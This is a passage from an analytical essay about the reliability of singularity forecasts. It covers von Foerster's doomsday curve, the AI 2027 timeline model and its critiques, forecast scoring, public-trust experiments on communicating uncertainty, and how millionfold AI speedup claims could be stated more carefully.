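| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades the world had more people than the curve predicted. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population began to fall below the curve around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still above the curve in 1994. The lines cross at about that time, so small differences between population estimates can explain the disagreement.

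The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. On the curve, growth keeps rising as doomsday approaches, but from the mid-1970s the real rate was below the curve's. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead of the curve, but it was growing at about 1.8% a year, while the curve implied 2.5%.

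Population stopped following the curve because people chose to have fewer children. IBTimes UK lists as reasons easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities. The birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) describes the earlier growth as a loop in which more people meant more inventors, whose inventions then supported more people. The loop broke when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. He suggests it may start again if money can buy AI researchers. This is a reason to take explosive growth seriously, but the old curve can't be used to predict when it would happen.

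Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date, 2026.87, an error of plus or minus 5.5 years. That range covers only the scatter of the data around the curve, not the possibility that population growth would stop following it. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, but an error of five and a half years makes the choice of a day meaningless. IBTimes UK reports a suggestion that the choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was also von Foerster's birthday.

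They could fairly say that they had only described what would happen if past growth continued. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed their conditions, which included no nuclear war and an unlimited supply of food. They also proposed halving the birth rate to avoid this outcome. When critics called the work "ridiculous", they defended the mathematics, and in 1962 they published a reply on the difference between projections and forecasts. The difference is real, because a projection shows only what follows from its assumptions. But they had also made a forecast when they wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

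When the date passed, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's view that the model had matched reality until demography changed. The article also called the growth exponential, which is wrong because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. PJ Media's *Dang It, We Missed 'Doomsday' Again* (2026) used the occasion to mock climate warnings, but the failure of a population curve has no bearing on models of the atmosphere.

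### The timeline model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* was also criticized for using a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the original model that dated its superhuman coder. That model is separate from the multipliers for later progress. One part of it extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to such a curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

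If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings take only fifty months. An AI that can do one-hour tasks and an AI that can do one-second tasks therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day, provided their first doublings take equally long. titotal objected that a forecast based on METR's data should depend more on those data, and that the curve fitted the historical record badly. He also found discrepancies between the published description and the code, and complained that people were treating a rough model as rigorous research.

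Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged several mistakes and revised the model. He and his colleagues still thought that the horizon could grow faster than exponentially. They argued that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI arrives, the horizon must reach infinity in a finite time. This is correct, but it supports any curve that does so, and gives no reason why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less. At 2%, with the same first doubling, the horizon would take more than twenty years to become infinite.

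titotal could find these problems because the authors had published their equations and code. Nobody could have made an equally precise criticism of Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology, which rests on his own judgement.

### What numbers are good for

A vague forecast is very hard to prove wrong. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. They had all agreed to that wording, but when Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, asked what odds they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The forecasts "AI will soon transform science" and "progress will be slower than enthusiasts think" have the same weakness.

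Numerical forecasts can be scored against what happens. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If METR is right about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's model scored at least 0.92 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1, because it gave such a large speedup less than a 4% chance. Sceptics have scored badly too. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

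Judging a forecaster's skill takes a long record, because events with a 4% chance do happen and a single result is weak evidence. The record for singularity forecasts is short, and the evidence that some people predict well comes mostly from questions about the next year or so. Properly scoring anyone's forecasts for a whole century would take a lifetime.

Even a poor numerical forecast can make an assumption explicit enough to test. Kurzweil's nine-year halving implies that a product launched in late 2022 would reach a quarter of Americans in about eight months, whereas the slower average implies more than four years. The Pew Research Center found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, fifteen months after its release. Kurzweil's figure predicted faster adoption than occurred, but it was closer than the average. This check is rough, because it covers one product and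 trying a free website is easier than buying a telephone, but nobody could have run it on the bare claim that change is getting faster.

### A doubter who expects the singularity

Some people who expect superhuman AI also reject forecasts of when it will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticizes a method that goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 1980s. The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, then extends the trend in computer prices until a machine can match it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, produced a far more elaborate version in 2020, with a median date around 2050.

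Yudkowsky argues that a brain and an AI program turn computation into intelligence in different ways, so the amount of computation one needs tells us little about how much the other needs. Similarly, the brain runs on about twenty watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive by estimating when computers will run on twenty watts. A reader defending him in the comments argued that computing power may be the best available basis for a forecast and still be no good.

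Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, replied that computing power is the natural place to start. He thinks computing power explains more of the progress in AI than human labour does, since it has grown by many orders of magnitude and the labour going into AI by only a few. Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's account of Moravec uncharitable. Moravec had expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to have the necessary computing power before 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to have it by 2030, so his forecast left a wide range of dates for AI itself.

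Christiano's own example from chess shows how much these comparisons can depend on the chosen level of performance. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's budget more than a thousandfold, which makes hardware look far more important. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software looks more important, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer.

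Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the millionfold figure, which he defended in 2007, because comparing nerves with wires is another attempt to predict what a machine will do from a measurement of the brain. His physical argument included no date for a machine that fast and no rate of progress. He refuses to name dates, but waiting can never disprove a prediction that superintelligence will arrive at some unspecified time.

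### Tests for a respectable number

These cases suggest that a numerical forecast should meet five conditions before anyone takes it seriously. It should define the quantity being forecast, so that the meaning doesn't shift, as Kurzweil's did from technology in general to AI. It should state a model that critics can examine, as titotal did with the one in *AI 2027*. It should give a range that allows for the model being wrong, unlike the range given for doomsday. It should show how much the answer changes when the inputs change, since Kurzweil's total falls from 28,700 to 240 within his own data. Finally, it should have consequences that people can observe early, as they could have observed population growth in the 1970s.

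A forecast can pass these tests and still be wrong. Von Foerster and his colleagues had a clear quantity, an explicit equation and a long run of data, and evidence against their forecast soon appeared. In that respect their work was more scientific than the "20,000 years" claim, even though it failed more dramatically.

| Test | A millionfold speedup in progress | Davidson and Houlden's forecast for AI software |
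|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Clear for speed of thought, missing for progress | Years of AI progress at the recent pace |
| Stated model | A ratio of component speeds, with no equation linking thought to progress | An explicit model with three main unknowns |
| Range | Usually a single number | 60% for more than three years of progress in one, 20% for more than ten |
| Sensitivity | One allowance cuts the speed of thought from ten million times to 10,000 | The result varies widely, and the probabilities reflect this |
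| Early signs | None stated | Some inputs are measurable now, but the forecast itself has to wait for full automation |

The millionfold claim is weakest in the step from faster thinking to faster technological progress. Drexler's derivation is a respectable estimate of how fast a brain-like machine might run, and an engineer can check his figures for heat and signal speed. There are no similar figures to check for technology as a whole. A defender of the claim could state how much of research consists of thinking, how fast the remaining steps could become, and how quickly discoveries get harder. They could also make testable predictions about what should happen along the way, for example that the first AI to think a thousand times as fast as a person would lead to a working molecular assembler within a year, though that prediction might well fail.

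Davidson and Houlden do much better, though their probabilities come partly from their own guesses about the inputs. Their forecast is also conditional, so nobody will be able to score it if AI never fully automates AI research. In the meantime, people can measure how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and Tadepalli attempts something close to this by estimating r. If better data put r well below 1, that would cast serious doubt on the forecast of ten years' progress in one, long before anyone had automated a laboratory.

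Sceptics who use numbers have to meet the same standard. A claim that AI can never speed up research more than tenfold, because experiments take up a tenth of research time, needs evidence for that share and a reason why it won't shrink. The estimate of 334 years of progress from a millionfold rise in research effort has an explicit equation, but it goes far beyond the data of Bloom and colleagues, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues needed to extend their own data by only 4%.

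## How singularity forecasts should be put to the public

Even when a forecast has a clear unit, a published model and an honest range, the public may hear only one startling number. Few people who hear that AI will speed up progress a millionfold will see the calculation, so the speaker has to choose how much of it to include. Some writers on AI worry most about frightening people with a figure that turns out to be nonsense, while others worry about reassuring people by leaving out a figure the speaker believes.

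### Whether to say the number

Bengio objected to the 20,000-year figure partly because he thought people lose credibility as scientists when they make such predictions. He also showed that the case for regulation doesn't need a number, writing that governments should start regulating AI right away because nobody knows how fast it will advance. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a frightening forecast can justify action, but it is less helpful to a government deciding how fast to act, because the pace of progress determines whether a law that takes five years to pass will come too late.

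Some critics would rather drop the subject. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. The editorial was about extinction, but people could make the same complaint about forecasts of extreme speedups, which also compete for attention with what AI is doing now.

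Amodei explains in *Machines of Loving Grace* why he had said little about AI's benefits. He thinks an AI company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist, and he dislikes hearing company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks a "sci-fi" tone, full of uploaded minds and space travel, makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what future is desirable.

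Amodei objects to a grandiose tone but still makes radical predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts a century of progress in biology within a decade, because he thinks a concrete vision advances the discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in "seconds or days". But he hasn't always avoided grand language. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He means this as a warning, but readers who dislike prophetic language may not distinguish it from prophecy.

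Zvi Mowshowitz and *AI 2027* both state their real estimates, however strange they sound. After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz told readers that anyone who gave superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance was making "a clear mistake". He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than people have, but also if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. He worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date when it is only a possibility.

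I agree that a speaker who expects upheaval next year shouldn't predict a decade of gradual change to sound sensible. An honest speaker also has to explain where a probability came from, because listeners who know what the speaker believes still can't tell whether the number came from a tested model or a hunch.

A public forecast can give a range and the conditions it depends on. METR's estimate for Anthropic was a factor of around two, with anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. The conditions can matter more than the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI is improving. So a forecaster who gives only a date for highly capable AI leaves out its effect on the economy, which experts dispute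 more than the pace of progress.

### What uncertainty does to trust

Speakers often leave out the range because they fear that people will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

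Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) extended the work to forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 British adults a figure for daily COVID-19 deaths, for either the past week or the coming week. The table gives average trust in the number on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | First experiment of 2020 | COVID-19 deaths, 2023 paper |
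|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| The figure with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| The figure with a vague warning | 3.51 | 3.76 |

In both experiments, the range made no statistically significant difference to trust, but the vague warning clearly reduced it. Forecasts did no worse than current figures. In a larger study by Kerr and colleagues, with 10,519 people in twelve countries, a range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 points, while the vague warning lowered it by 0.26. The range didn't significantly lower trust in the people who produced the number.

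Small differences in wording affected trust. When van der Bles and colleagues gave a range without a central figure, or wrote the uncertainty as "±99,000", trust fell by about half a point. Adding the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but only because readers didn't notice that it meant anything. The pattern was similar for immigration, where people's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the range. Among 1,531 readers who answered questions about a real unemployment article on the BBC News website, those who saw the rate with a range noticed the uncertainty and trusted the number as much as those who saw it without one.

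The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths. In their own studies, admitting uncertainty never increased trust, so speakers shouldn't expect it to.

Singularity forecasts also differ greatly from these figures. The COVID-19 forecast was for one week ahead, and its range was about threefold, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the last step to superintelligence ran from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. A listener might decide that people who give such a range don't really know, and would be right. Forecasts should be presented so that people trust a number as much as it deserves, and this one doesn't deserve much trust.

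People may not react to the width of a range unless it is pointed out to them. In one of the 2020 experiments, halving or doubling the range did not change how uncertain the figure seemed. A forecaster whose range covers five orders of magnitude should therefore say plainly that it is enormous.

### What moves public concern

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether dramatic forecasts about AI worry people. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). None of the dates changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

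Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. If so, this is the nearest thing to evidence for leaving out figures that people won't believe. But they didn't test that explanation, and people can disbelieve one date without distrusting everything else the speaker says. The university's own news item also shows how easily a result changes when it is retold. It says near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, whereas the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) says that they generally did not increase concern about job loss.

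*Nature*'s complaint about distraction is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines strengthened belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout.

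One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was borderline significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi make a good case that extinction headlines don't crowd out other worries in people's minds, at least immediately after reading, but their experiments can't show whether such headlines crowd out other subjects in newspapers or parliaments.

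Warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. One proposed reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a repeatedly doubling quantity grows. This bias would make large progress multipliers particularly hard to grasp.

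A long discussion may change people's estimates more than a headline does. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so we can't tell how much the arguments mattered. We also don't know how long the change lasted.

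For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the messaging firm Engagious asked focus groups to turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened. It concluded that a case for safety rules works best if it starts with jobs and children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and ends with catastrophe. Focus groups are weak evidence, and a message that tests well may still be false.

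No participant in these experiments read a forecast of how many times faster AI would make progress, so the results can't show whether a millionfold forecast discredits a sound claim beside it more than a tenfold one does. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving everybody the same well-supported statement about AI, adding a tenfold forecast for some people and a millionfold forecast for others, and asking how much each group believed the original statement. They should also ask what people thought would speed up, because many might confuse faster thinking with faster progress.

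### "The singularity is here"

In 2026 several executives made even bolder claims without giving numbers. In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Elon Musk and then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said it had already arrived.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that as far as he knew none of them had defined "singularity", so he tried several definitions. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI through brain implants, which hasn't happened. Nor has technology escaped human control, because we could still switch the machines off. By Good's standard, AI would have to surpass everybody at all intellectual work. As part of a bet, Marcus had listed ten things such an AI should be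 able to do, and by his count today's systems could do at most two.

His reply is convincing because he says what each definition would require. His weakest evidence is that companies are hiring people again after boasting that AI would replace them. This evidence is relevant to claims about jobs, but AI could improve very quickly while companies still needed staff.

Marcus thought Hassabis's metaphor, that we are in the foothills of the singularity, was "safer". It is safer for Hassabis because nobody can disprove it, but listeners learn from it only that the singularity is supposed to be near. Bostrom's comparison, which The Week also quotes, is even harder to test. He said that we might pass into the singularity without noticing, as somebody falls through the edge of a black hole.

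Marcus's own forecast became firmer as he went on. He first wrote that superintelligence would "most likely" not come this decade. In the next paragraph he doubted that there would be any single moment called the singularity, but said that if there was, it wouldn't come this decade. The Week quoted only the second forecast, which didn't include "most likely".

An executive who thinks the singularity has begun could make a claim that others can check. For example, Altman could have said how much faster OpenAI's models were improving than two years earlier, and how much of the change was due to AI. A factor of two would have made a less exciting headline, but people could have debated whether it was true. METR's later work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can attempt such an estimate.

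### The dates of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put a date in the title of their forecast, AI 2027. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 was only their most likely single year, a distinction that was correct but easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

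Readers noticed the later revisions more than the reasons for them. In *The Approach of the 2030s*, Twyman wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to the 2030s because AI was taking longer than expected to write code on its own, and added, "It is all confusing to me as a layperson." But the dates had moved largely because the new model assumed less help from AI along the way. Twyman is only one reader, but his confusion is understandable. Then, in November 2026, the dates moved back to 2027.

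Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and defending the old dates out of pride would have been worse. But people who know a forecast mainly by its title will see each revision as a failure or a vindication. A title without a year would have made the forecast easier to revise, though fewer people might have read it.

Short versions also lose detail. Lifland and his colleagues' update gave METR's range and its guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. In a shorter statement quoted by thezvi, Lifland wrote that METR estimated "nearly 2x acceleration in Anthropic's progress due to AI". This leaves out the range and changes AI's share from a factor of about 1.7 to nearly two.

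Lifland also said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence. Lifland gave a specific time range, but readers couldn't be sure what he feared would happen. Anyone who gives a date for losing control should say what people would no longer be able to do, such as shut down an AI system.

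### When the conditions disappear

Public reports of careful forecasts can also leave out their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters see an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100, on a demanding definition, and a median year of 2047 if it does arrive. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2047, so a newspaper that reported "forecasters expect general AI by 2047" would overstate the forecast.

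The institute also asked for a forecast that could be checked sooner, of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when they answered. That same spring, METR reported a result of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts may therefore have been too cautious, but they were precise enough to check within months.

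Executives tend to speak more firmly on stage than in writing. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Gizmodo contrasted his Davos statement, and similar ones by Musk and Altman, with the view of the "average expert". The contrast is fair, but an average hides how much experts disagree, and readers would have learned more from the "could" in Amodei's essay.

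### Five centuries in five years

A story can convey a speedup better than a number. In a February 2026 post, which Twyman reproduces at length, Kokotajlo imagined trillions of superhuman AIs thinking and acting at least a hundred times as fast as humans. To show how this might feel to us, he asked readers to picture someone in England who experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else. To this person, the period from 1520 to 2020 would feel like five years.

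Kings and religions come and go in the first three years, but daily life hardly changes. A steam engine appears late in the second year, and the narrator doesn't understand why people are excited about it. Railways, the telegraph, electric light and aeroplanes arrive in the fourth year. The horses have gone by the middle of the fifth, and in November everybody is carrying a smartphone, which the narrator can't use until a child explains it.

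The story shows what "a hundred times as fast" means over an ordinary lifetime, which the number alone doesn't. It also shows that a constant multiplier can bring very uneven change, and that people may overlook the inventions that matter most. Kokotajlo thinks the story may even understate what is coming, because the human population grew from about 400 million to seven billion over those centuries, and the number of AIs would grow far more. AIs would also become faster and much more intelligent.

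But the story assumes that action speeds up as much as thought, which has been disputed throughout the debate. The people around the narrator do everything a hundred times as fast, including building ships, harvesting wheat and raising children. To the narrator, a pregnancy lasts less than three days, and the fourteen years from approval of the Large Hadron Collider to its first beams last about seven weeks. Kokotajlo writes "thinking and acting", but the arguments about experiments and construction are about whether AI could act that fast.

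The choice of centuries also matters, because a story that ran from 1020 to 1520 would have the same multiplier but would not include the arrival of railways. British income per person rose roughly twentyfold between 1520 and 2020, about as much as it would in 300 years of 1% growth. If a year of progress means 1% growth, the narrator sees sixty years of progress in each year rather than a hundred.

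At a million times normal speed, the story would be useless for imagining what such change would be like to live through. The five centuries would pass in less than four and a half hours, and the Second World War would last about three minutes. Nobody would have time to change jobs, learn to use a telephone or form an opinion about Darwin. The hundredfold version is vivid because the narrator is still just able to take part.

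A vivid story can also make an outcome seem more likely than the evidence suggests. Kokotajlo introduces his story with "if all goes well" and asks what the transition might feel like, so he isn't offering it as proof. Anyone who retells it should keep the "if" and say that the hundredfold speed is an assumption.

### Rewriting a millionfold claim

A typical version of the claim is that "AI will think a million times faster than people, so centuries of technological progress will take hours." The first half usually rests on a comparison of chips with neurons, and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why that comparison is misleading. The second half equates the speed of thought with the speed of progress.

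Replacing the million with a smaller multiplier would not be enough, because listeners also need to know how long things would take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates this with a simulation in which researchers test ideas one at a time. Intelligence determines only how well they choose the next idea. The chance that a test is useful is

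β + (1 − β) × r

where β is the researcher's skill at choosing, from 0 to 1, and r is the share of available ideas that would work. If good ideas are very rare, a researcher with a β of 0.9 finds them up to nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1.

In a digital field with quick tests, the better researcher finished 8.6 times as fast as the other. In a physical field where each test took a hundred times as long, the figure was 8.9. But even a researcher who chose perfectly needed about 900 units of time in the physical field, compared with nine in the digital one. "Nine times as fast" can therefore describe a revolution that takes a week or one that takes two years. Luuk's model assumes that the length of a test is fixed, so it isn't evidence that better tools won't shorten tests.

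A careful speaker could defend something like this:

> Computer parts work millions of times faster than nerve cells, but today's AI systems don't think nearly a million times faster than people. If AI learns to do everything a human researcher does, technology as a whole might advance about ten times as fast as in recent decades, with a range of two to a hundred. Mathematics and software would probably speed up most, and medicine and construction least. The range is my own judgement, because nobody has measured such a speedup.

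The central figure is MacAskill and Moorhouse's. The lower end of the range allows for bottlenecks that persist, and the upper end for the much faster progress that Amodei thinks possible in biology over a longer period. The statement gives a central number with a range instead of only warning that everything is uncertain. In the experiments, giving a number with a range did little harm to trust. The condition is in the same sentence as the forecast because a journalist may quote only that sentence.

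Other speakers will prefer different numbers, and anyone who expects a millionfold speedup should say so. They should also say which tools would let a year-long experiment finish in 32 seconds, and when they expect the first of those tools to exist.
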